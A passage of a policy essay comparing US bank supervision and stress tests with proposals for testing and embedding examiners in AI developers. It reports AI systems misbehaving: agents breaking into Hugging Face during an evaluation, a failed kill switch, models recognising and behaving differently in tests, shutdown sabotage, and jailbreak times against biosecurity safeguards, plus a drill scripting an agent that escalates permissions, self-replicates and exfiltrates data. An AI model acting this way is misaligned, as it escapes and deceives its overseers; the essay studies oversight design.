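| Models | The Fed published descriptions and examples, but not everything a bank needed to reproduce its result | The Fed publishes full documentation, and the public can comment on important changes |
| Each bank's results | The Fed published them each June | No change |

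Banks have long known the scenario before the Fed ran the test. They couldn't easily take advantage of it in that year's test, because the Fed tested their balance sheets as of 31 December, before the scenario came out. The Fed has also published its general approach to designing scenarios since 2013.

In 2019, the Federal Reserve agreed to reveal more about its stress test models by publishing important equations and the losses it would project on sample portfolios of loans. A bank could use these to estimate its own result well, but couldn't reproduce it exactly.

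The secrecy became harder to defend in 2020, when the stress capital buffer made the Fed's models directly determine a legal requirement. While the test was mainly a supervisory exercise, the Fed could argue that it needed some surprise. In December 2024 bank trade associations sued, arguing that the Fed should have to publish drafts of its models and scenarios for public comment, as American agencies usually do with new rules. The Fed had already announced that month that it would change its approach, and in October 2025 it published the models in full along with its proposals.

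### The rules of 30 September 2026

The Fed's board voted six to one on 30 September 2026 to adopt two final stress test rules (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* describes them as largely the same as the previous year's proposals.

The first rule requires the Fed to ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on any material changes to its models. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025) sets out the proposed calendar, under which the Fed would publish draft scenarios by 15 October and allow 30 days for comments. The rule also makes the test stricter for banks with large trading businesses. The Fed will test them against two different market shocks each year and count whichever causes the bank the larger loss.

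The second rule bases a bank's buffer on the average of its last two results, starting in 2028. If a bank's capital ratio fell 3 percentage points in one year's test and 5 in the next, its buffer would be based on a fall of 4. With $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would need $10 billion less capital in the second year than under the old formula. Averaging helps if the jump came from a change in the scenario or from chance, but if the bank had become riskier, it would have too little capital for a year. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing the total.

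In its 2025 proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, the Federal Reserve argued that banks would plan better, and might lend more, if they knew how much capital a new line of business would require. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has also said that public comments could help the Fed correct deficiencies in its models. An unpredictable requirement is costly because a bank that can't forecast its buffer has to keep spare capital in case the buffer rises.

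Barr cast the only vote against, for reasons he had set out the year before in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). The statement compared the proposed new models for loan, trading and operational losses with the existing ones. In the 2024 or 2025 test, the new models would have made banks' capital ratios look about 1 percentage point higher, a difference worth about $115 billion. The Fed expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies on banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

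He also expected the comments to push requirements down. Banks have reason to complain about models that overstate their losses, but not about models that understate them. Academics and advocacy groups can point out the understated losses, but they have fewer staff and much less money at stake. Maxine Waters and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on the banking committees in Congress, made a similar argument in a letter to Bowman, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Congressional Democrats accuse Fed of ‘gutting’ stress tests* (2026).

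Banks can also game the tests. In the late 2010s, some bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, they would have expired, and replacing them would have been far too expensive. Barr thinks that fully publishing the models will make such tactics easier, because banks can look for assets whose risks the models understate. Many banks could also buy the same assets and then suffer losses together if the models are wrong.

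The episode only partly supports him, since the banks gamed the tests without the full models. They only needed to know roughly what kind of recession to expect. The results were also predictable from one year to the next. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that the losses the Fed projected for each bank in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those it projected in 2014. Publishing the models will probably still increase gaming.

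Barr's warning that the models would stop adapting already has some support. In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider public comments on the models. It still ran the 2026 test, using models it described as largely unchanged (Federal Reserve, 2026), but the results didn't change any bank's requirement. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation he had predicted. It may be a single delay while the new system starts, but if the Fed regularly postpones updates because of comments, his comparison with OFHEO will look much stronger.

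His own solution is to stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. The Fed would raise the fixed requirements to make up for the lost buffers, and could then keep its models private, change them quickly and try several scenarios at once. 鲍 reported in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, also wants the test to become a supervisory tool. Barr concedes that the fixed requirements would fit each bank less well. A cautious bank and a risky one of the same type might have to hold the same capital, unless the Fed set an individual requirement for the risky one, a power Barr would reserve for exceptional cases.

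## Running stress tests on AI developers

Bank supervisors use stress tests to estimate how much capital a bank would lose in a given recession. For an AI developer, "stress test" could mean several things. A *capability test* measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. A *response test* measures how well the developer's staff detect and stop a system that is misbehaving. A *financial test* estimates whether the company could still pay its bills after a shock. A developer could do well on some of these tests and badly on others. For example, a rich company with a fairly harmless model might have nobody on duty at night who can switch it off.

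The financial test is the most like the banks' tests and probably the easiest to run, because everything in it is measured in dollars. As a rough example, suppose Anthropic's revenue halves for two years, from about $70 billion a year to $35 billion, and nobody will invest more. If its computing contracts cost $80 billion a year, over the two years it owes $160 billion and takes in $70 billion, which leaves a gap of $90 billion before wages and other costs. It had $131 billion before its listing and then raised more than $107 billion, so it would probably survive.

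A developer with less cash might not, and its suppliers could be in trouble at the same time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 warns that AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it easier for trouble to spread. The big companies building data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt this year, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. A useful financial test would therefore put developers, cloud companies and chipmakers through the same slump, as supervisors did with 19 banks in 2009.

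### How current AI tests compare with the banks'

| Feature | Large American banks | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common scenario | The same recession for every bank | Developers mostly choose their own tests, though some outside tests cover many models |
| Comparable measure | Fall in capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Scores on shared capability tests, but no standard measure of how well developers respond |
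| Pass mark | A fixed capital ratio in 2009, and a formula now | Mostly set by each developer |
| Automatic consequence | Limits on dividends if capital is too low | Mostly left to each developer |
| Publication by name | Every year | Developers publish their own results, and governments publish some |
| Help for those that fail | Treasury capital in 2009 | Voluntary guidance |

Developers usually release a major model with a *system card*, a document that describes the tests they ran and what they found. These cards name the model and often include unflattering results. But two developers may give their models different tools or numbers of attempts, so a reader can't safely compare the scores in their cards.

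Outside testers can give every model the same questions. Scale AI, which produces data for training and testing models, has released a chemistry test that it built with the US government's AI testing centre. The centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models generally got around half the answers right, and the best got about 67 percent.

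It isn't obvious what would count as a pass for an AI model. A bank should lose as little as possible in a stress test, but a model with a high chemistry score is more useful to both honest chemists and poisoners. A capability score therefore works more like a G-SIB score, because a regulator can use it to decide how strong the safeguards need to be. A pass mark would better suit Scale's other finding, that models answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. A regulator could require a model to refuse most of the questions that experts rate as high-risk while still answering the harmless ones.

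Another possible measure is how long experts need to get past a model's safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute timed its experts against the safeguards on biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave about ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The measure depends on the testers' skill, and the Institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

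Developers set thresholds in their own safety frameworks and mostly decide for themselves what happens when a model crosses one. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September 2026 over safety concerns. The cancellation was costly, but no rule made it automatic. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them but sets no common pass mark. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it hadn't disclosed the text, the metrics or the starting date. It still hadn't released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

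The American government has also become less open about its test results. CAISSI, its centre for testing AI, abruptly stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. Two former officials said a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings to please the industry, while others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more money. The Federal Reserve is better protected from such pressure because the Dodd-Frank Act requires it to publish a summary of its stress test results.

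The hardest feature of the 2009 bank stress tests to copy is the help for those that fail. Those tests found banks short of money, which the Treasury could supply. If a test finds that an AI model deceives its users, there may be no known fix, however much the government is willing to spend. The alternative is to limit what the model may do until somebody finds one.

### An industry-funded testing body

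In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would supply several of the missing features. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. TechCentral reports that AI developers would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats. It would test models for cyber and biological dangers, deception and risks from AI agents. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would also help slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

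The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day. Dario Amodei agreed that someone should test the models but wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe ones. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to the voluntary stage. He pointed out that comparable bodies, including the Basel Committee, had worked because ignoring them carried penalties.

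Wheeler's objection is more serious than the worry about who pays. Brokers pay for FINRA too, but most have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. Credit rating agencies had a worse arrangement before 2008, because a bond issuer that disliked one agency's rating could hire another. Hassabis's plan would create only one body, so developers couldn't switch to a more lenient one. But until the tests became compulsory, a developer that expected to fail could refuse to take part, and the few companies funding the body could threaten to leave.

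Elon Musk suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find flaws, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version of this in 2025, testing models that were already public.

Testing shortly before release also misses what developers do with a model earlier. In July, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that OpenAI itself was running. Hassabis also doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing models before and after release.

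### Hughes's proposal and the Fed's scenarios

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook and a non-resident fellow at the Brookings Institution, proposed a response test in the Financial Times in September 2026. In his scenarios, AI systems gain control of power grids, payment systems or transport. Each company would have to prove that its staff could override the system by hand or shut it down. Government supervisors would oversee the tests, and companies wouldn't see the scenarios beforehand.

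The Federal Reserve publishes its bank stress-test scenarios, but it kept its models partly secret. Hughes wrongly says the Fed keeps the scenarios secret so that banks can't rehearse.

His proposal still holds despite the mistake, because secrecy matters more when testing a firm's response than when testing its balance sheet. Banks traditionally saw the scenario too late to change the balance sheet being tested, but an AI developer that learned the scenario a week early could schedule its best engineers to work during the test.

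The Fed's test is also only a calculation, while Hughes wants a live drill. A developer's staff could show that they can stop their own model, but they couldn't restart a power grid, so the companies that run the grid would have to take part.

### The Bank of England's 2027 test

Financial regulators are preparing to test the firms that depend on AI. In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for AI-specific stress tests in financial services (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). The trade body UK Finance reported that by July the Bank of England was considering AI scenarios, with an emphasis on incidents that hit many firms at once and leave little time to respond. In November the Bank confirmed that its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test would include a frontier AI scenario.

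According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the scenario will cover the disruption AI could cause at financial firms and how the firms respond and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 88 percent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. A separate exercise in December 2026 will test how the authorities coordinate when several AI incidents happen at once.

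The 2027 test will probably be very different from an American bank stress test. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the series as exploratory. The Bank invites systemically important firms to take part voluntarily, in rotation, and publishes general themes. Participants in the 2024 test modelled the effects of a hypothetical disruption and discussed their responses in workshops. The Bank can also invite companies it doesn't regulate as observers and advisers, so an AI developer might attend without being assessed.

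An exploratory test can lead to a firm standard. After the 2022 test, whose scenario was corrupted data in a retail payment system, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee revised its "impact tolerance" for payments, the most disruption it is prepared to accept. An AI regulator could likewise run a few ungraded tests before it sets a pass mark.

Australia's financial regulator also plans to run its first AI stress tests in 2027, according to UA.News' *Australia’s APRA to conduct AI risk stress tests*. In an article on interest.co.nz, Mendonca and Baily call for stress tests for failures that hit many firms together. They also want systemically important AI providers to show that they have backup capacity and that customers could replace them in practice.

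### An illustrative response test

This exercise is an illustration with invented numbers. It roughly follows the phases in voluntary guidance that three US agencies issued in October 2026 for incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists the phases as preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

A developer uses AI agents to maintain its own software. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, examiners test its staff by running a harmless script. The script leaves the same traces in the developer's records as an agent giving itself new permissions, starting copies of itself on spare computers and sending data to an outside server, which the examiners control. Only two people at the company know the date in advance. The script ignores the automatic off switch, so the staff have to stop it by hand. Fladgate reports that a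 real automated switch failed on 20 September, and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it.

| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From the first unauthorised action until an alert reaches a person | 30 minutes | 22 minutes |
| From the alert until someone orders a stop | 15 minutes | 41 minutes |
| From the order until the last copy stops | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
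| From the alert until the company notifies the regulator | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| How many of the script's 40 actions the staff find within a day | At least 38 | 38 |
| How many of 20 harmless decoys the staff shut down | At most 2 | 1 |

The developer has to meet every limit to pass. It fails because the engineer on duty saw the alert but had no authority to stop the agent, and two managers didn't answer their phones. The test includes decoys, which are ordinary activity that looks odd, because without them a company could pass by switching everything off whenever anything unusual happened.

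The three time limits up to the final stop add up to 75 minutes, and the developer took 88. If the number of copies doubled every 15 minutes, one agent would become 32 in 75 minutes and about 58 in 88. After two hours there would be 256. A regulator could set the limits by deciding how many copies it could tolerate and working back to the time allowed, but it would need evidence of how fast real agents spread.

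A failed test automatically restricts the developer. Until it passes a retest with a different scenario, a person has to approve every new permission and every new copy for its agents. If it fails again, it can't give more capable agents access to its internal systems. It keeps serving its customers throughout, as a bank does when it falls short of its capital requirement. The examiners also show it how developers that passed organise their night shifts. In this case the company can easily fix the problem by giving the engineer on duty the authority to order a stop.

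A developer could pass a single drill by luck. One that could handle only 70 percent of plausible scenarios would pass one drill 70 percent of the time, but would pass three different drills in a row only about a third of the time. A script is also less inventive than a capable model, so examiners could let an expert steer it, which would make the drill more realistic but harder to repeat identically at another company. Frequent drills could also teach staff to assume that alerts aren't real, so nobody should confirm that an alert was a drill until staff have stopped the agent.

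### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a bank's loans stay the same when a supervisor examines them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked AI models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect answer scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported signs that some of their models do.

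Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real work. They can also compare the results with the model's behaviour after release and look for signs in its internal workings that it recognised the test. All these checks could still miss a rare danger, so a regulator should give bad results more weight than good ones. Sabotaging a shutdown in a test is worrying even if the model recognised the test, whereas good behaviour is reassuring only if it probably didn't.

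The response test avoids much of this problem because it grades people and uses a script in place of the misbehaving model. But if the developer relies on other AI models to watch its agents, those models might also recognise a drill.

### Secret questions and tests that become too easy

Developers can train a model on a published test, either deliberately or because the questions end up in its training data. Max Fenkell, who runs government relations at Scale, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on those questions without getting equally good at the underlying task. Scale therefore keeps its chemistry questions private. In July the US standards agency NIST launched a programme that grades models on data the agency keeps private (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

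Private questions can leak if testers send them through the developer's own service, because the developer's computers receive every one. Testers therefore need either a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions or a copy of the model to run on their own machines. Private tests can also have flaws that no one notices, so testers could publish their methods and old questions and let outside experts inspect the current ones. This would preserve some of the scrutiny that Barr's critics want for the Fed's models, without giving developers the answers in advance.

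Even a secret test stops being useful once most models get nearly everything right. On a test with 600 questions, scores of 98 and 99 percent differ by six answers, which could easily be chance. Harder questions solve this problem but make it difficult to compare this year's models with last year's, unless testers also run some old models on the new questions. The Fed has an easier job because it can make the hypothetical recession in its stress test more severe without changing what it measures.

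Response tests have a similar problem, since agents may get faster. If the number of copies doubled every 5 minutes, the 75-minute limit would in theory allow more than 32,000 copies. To keep the number at 32, the regulator would have to cut the limit to 25 minutes.

### What to publish, and when

Publishing a developer's weaknesses can help attackers. If a regulator announces that a named developer takes an hour to notice stolen passwords at night, criminals learn whom to attack and when. Announcing a bank's shortfall when there is no Treasury money to cover it carries a similar danger, because the public learns about the problem before anyone can fix it.

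Security researchers often deal with this by telling a company about a flaw privately and publishing it later, commonly after 90 days. Within a month, a regulator could publish the developer's name and whether it passed. It could release the timings once the developer had fixed the problem, and never publish the technical details of how to exploit it. Other developers that might have the same weakness could get more detail in confidence.

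Publishing only general themes, as the Bank of England does, is safer still, but a hospital choosing between two models could not tell which developer had failed and would have to take the developers' word. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that trust in institutions, without verifiable evidence, is not enough reason to accept AI's high-stakes outputs.

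A delay also needs a fixed end. If officials could extend it whenever publication might cause harm, a developer could keep asking for more time, and the officials might agree because the results embarrassed them too. Congress could require court approval for any extension beyond 90 days. It could also require the regulator to publish the number of results it was holding back, so outsiders would know if it had stopped publishing.

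## Placing examiners inside the firms

A drill tests how a developer's staff behave on one night. American regulators monitor large banks all year through *resident examiners*, who work inside the bank but are employed by its supervisors. Anthropic has begun to copy this arrangement, but its outside evaluators have no legal powers.

### A year inside a large bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gives each large national bank an examiner-in-charge and a team of specialists in areas such as lending, trading and technology. The Federal Reserve has a separate team for the bank's parent company. An OCC team's year runs roughly like this:

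- The examiner-in-charge writes a plan that directs most of the work to the areas where the bank seems to be taking the most risk.
- Examiners regularly meet managers, risk officers and internal auditors. They read the papers that go to the board and its committees, the auditors' findings, and reports on problem loans and breached trading limits.
- Several times a year, a group spends weeks on one subject and checks a sample of the files itself.
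- Every quarter the team updates its assessment of the bank's risks.
- At the end of the cycle it rates the bank and meets the directors.

By law, banks must give examiners the records they ask for, so an examiner can compare what a manager said in a meeting with what the risk department wrote. Hughes describes the job as judging how well a bank's leaders manage risk, which takes more than checking that the paperwork is complete.

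An examiner who finds a weakness usually starts with a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that the bank fix the problem by a certain date. If the bank doesn't, the agency can negotiate a formal agreement or issue a cease-and-desist order, which courts will enforce. It can also fine the bank or remove its managers. The examiner needs the agency's lawyers and senior officials to support any of these steps.

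Regulators publish most formal orders but keep the ratings, examination reports and ordinary demands confidential, and banks aren't allowed to publish them either. This secrecy makes it easier for managers to be frank and reduces the risk that criticism will start a run. It also means outsiders can't tell whether examiners missed a problem or found it and did nothing.

The OCC limits an examiner-in-charge to five years at one bank, according to Hughes. Senior examiners must also wait a year after leaving the agency before taking a paid job at a bank they recently supervised. These rules don't stop all improper contact. In 2014 Goldman Sachs discovered that an employee who had worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was getting confidential documents from a former colleague there. Both men pleaded guilty.

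### What changed after 2008

Before the crisis, each regional Federal Reserve Bank largely supervised the large firms in its own area. In 2010 the Federal Reserve set up a committee of officials from across the system to direct supervision of the largest ones, which moved much of the New York Fed's authority to Washington. Examiners also began to review the same subject at several banks at once. A team that sees only one bank may come to think that bank's practices are normal, and comparing it with others makes this mistake less likely.

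Having many examiners doesn't guarantee that they look in the right place. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 40 people from the New York Fed and 70 from the OCC worked inside JPMorgan. None of them sat in the bank's chief investment office, whose derivatives trades in London lost more than $6 billion that year. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that the New York Fed had planned examinations of that office in 2008 and 2010 but carried out neither. This was partly because a 2011 reorganisation had replaced many of the people who knew about the office.

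### The Beim report

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had done so little before the crisis. Many of the staff Beim interviewed thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so had looked less hard for problems and pushed less hard to get them fixed. One said that regulatory capture had set in within three weeks of their starting the job.

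Beim also reported that examiners at the New York Fed were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus weakened their findings before a bank saw them. He recommended hiring more independent-minded experts and encouraging them to disagree.

The report is good evidence of what the staff believed, and the New York Fed had no obvious motive to commission unfair criticism of itself. But people looking back on a disaster tend to think they should have been bolder, and the interviews can't show which losses a tougher examiner would have prevented.

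### Carmen Segarra's recordings

The New York Fed hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. She refused, and in May 2012 the New York Fed fired her.

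Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts. In one, supervisors discuss a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold some shares for it temporarily. The team's head, Michael Silva, thought the deal was legal but "shady". The team planned to challenge Goldman but asked its questions gently at the meeting. Afterwards one employee suggested reassuring Goldman that the questions weren't a criticism, so that it would keep volunteering such information.

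The New York Fed said that it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and that it had fired Segarra entirely because of her performance. Goldman said it had long taken a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A judge had already dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the guidance she relied on wasn't a law or regulation, so the court never decided why she lost her job.

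The excerpts, which journalists chose, aren't enough to settle whether Segarra was right about Goldman's policy, but they show how an examiner can become deferential without being corrupt. The team had a legal right to Goldman's records, but it couldn't ask for a document it didn't know existed, so it wanted Goldman's staff to keep talking. Dudley told a Senate hearing that November that he thought of a supervisor as more like a fire warden than a police officer, and a fire warden also depends on cooperation.

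### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Hughes says Amodei promised them entry badges and company computers.

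Amodei wants developers to slow down and considers evaluators the key to verifying any promise to do so. If a company promised to test a new model for two months before its own engineers used it, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept the promise, but someone with access to its internal systems could look up when the engineers started using the model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators can check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts".

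Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. He committed Anthropic to the plan immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had started work there. They have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when they really matter.

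That exception could be important. A source told Reuters that information that companies treat as valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a new design might make a model cheaper to run but its reasoning harder for people to read. Evaluators would need to know about the design, but it would be a trade secret.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, according to a company post quoted in Spanish in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories set beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

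Only METR has this much access. Anthropic has set up two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of these evaluators is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called on 30 November for a law requiring embedded evaluators. His outline would also let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), but it ties that power to safety testing, a separate item from the evaluators.

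Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman promised soon after the September essay that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that any have started. CNA says both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

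### Proposals for government examiners

Hughes wants Congress to create a federal agency with examiners in every frontier laboratory, beginning at the design stage of a model. The examiners would need to understand the technology and be willing to use their powers, because bank supervisors have sometimes found dangers and failed to act on them (the Federal Reserve said much the same about its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank). He would also move lead examiners to another company after three years instead of the OCC's five, because AI changes quickly.

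A shorter term would leave less time for friendships to form, but also less time for informed supervision. If a new lead examiner needs a year to learn how a laboratory works, a three-year limit leaves two years of fully informed supervision, compared with four under the OCC's rule. JPMorgan's case shows what can happen when the people who know about a risk leave. Hughes's limit would do less harm if it applied only to the lead examiner and the other examiners left at different times.

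Rotation also makes it harder to protect trade secrets, because there are so few frontier developers. An examiner who finished a posting at Anthropic might start one at OpenAI the next month. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose companies' trade secrets, and a new agency would need equally strict rules for any contractors. These protections would weaken a developer's case for withholding its architecture from examiners.

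*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document from November, also calls for federal examiners inside companies developing the most advanced models. It cites as precedents the oversight of major financial institutions and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff who monitor contractors as they build weapons. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would check safeguards during model development. They would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions.

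The framework's most useful addition is a rulebook. Within six months, government agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards each level requires. Without a rulebook, an evaluator can mostly check only whether a company keeps its own promises, and a company that promises little will pass easily. Segarra's lawsuit failed for a related reason, because she had accused Goldman of falling short of guidance that wasn't binding.

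### Why legal powers matter

| | OCC examiner at a large bank | METR's team at Anthropic | Examiner under the November framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The OCC, from fees that banks must pay | METR, which under Anthropic's conditions can't depend on the company financially | Not specified |
| Who can dismiss the examiner? | The OCC | METR, and no law stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement | The federal government |
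| Who receives the findings? | The bank and its regulators; the public sees most formal orders | Anthropic and, after any redactions, the public | Not specified |
| Can the examiner compel a change? | Yes, through the agency | No | Not specified |

Banks pay for the OCC's examiners, so who pays can't be the decisive difference. Whether the firm can switch to another regulator matters more. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide escaped the OCC's supervision by changing its legal form, which put it under a smaller agency that had presented itself as less antagonistic. Congress abolished that agency in 2010.

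AI developers choose their own evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they will be invited back, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A panel advising California's governor suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the largest developers hire a federally licensed verifier, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Hughes objects that a company that hires its own evaluator recreates the conflict of interest that discredited credit rating agencies before 2008.

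Suppose METR's team finds that Anthropic's monitoring misses a third of what its AI agents do, four days before the company plans to start training a more capable model. The team can warn the managers and publish its concerns, but the managers can start the training anyway. If OCC examiners found something that could quickly ruin a bank, the OCC could issue a temporary order that took effect immediately. An order might still come too late, but the bank's managers know the OCC can issue one, so they have more reason to listen to a warning. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (2026) made the general point in a coalition letter that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

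METR has one advantage over a bank examiner, which is that it can take a disagreement to the public. Segarra had to make secret recordings to do that. Publicity is also safer than in banking, because an AI developer has no depositors who might run. But publicity works only if customers, investors or politicians care enough to respond, and they may struggle to judge a technical dispute when part of the evidence is redacted.

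Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and that large banks get whole teams. JPMorgan's 110 examiners in 2012 covered about 260,000 employees, or one for every 2,400. Anthropic is much smaller, so METR's ratio of reviewers to employees is probably better. The stronger part of Krell's objection is that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will have to leave some areas unexamined. METR's reports would be more useful if they listed those areas, so that readers wouldn't mistake silence for approval.

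Under the November framework, examiners would work inside the company on federal authority instead of at its invitation. The framework doesn't specify whether an examiner could order a developer to stop training or would have to refer the problem to another agency. Congress would need to settle that before the examiners started work, because if they could only send a report to Washington, the developer could finish training the model while officials decided what to do.

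## Whether the bank reforms needed a crisis

Regulators would need a new law to apply most of the tools described so far to AI developers. Congress passed the bank versions within two years of the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, which may suggest that it would not have acted without a crisis that severe.

That conclusion is easier to test if it includes a date, because otherwise anyone could reply that the rules would have come eventually. The dated version is that without the 2008 crisis, designation, surcharges, living wills and stress tests would not have become law by about 2011. By the end of that year, Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act and the Basel Committee had agreed on the surcharge, although the Federal Reserve didn't write it into American rules until 2015.

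We can't observe whether the bank reforms would have passed without the crash, but other evidence bears on the claim that they needed one. The claim would look weak if American officials were already close to adopting these tools in 2007, or if other countries adopted similar ones in calm periods. It would look stronger if the same proposals failed before September 2008 and passed afterwards.

### Policy windows and focusing events

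The political scientist John Kingdon spent four years interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In a 1984 book, he used the interviews to explain why governments take up some issues and ignore others. He described three processes, or "streams", that mostly run separately. Officials notice problems. Specialists develop proposals, often for years and without an urgent problem to solve. Elections and changes in the public mood determine what politicians want to do.

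A *policy window* opens when a problem suddenly looks urgent or a new government takes office. It usually closes soon, so a proposal has little chance unless somebody has already worked it out and can present it as a solution to the problem. Kingdon called people who do this *policy entrepreneurs*.

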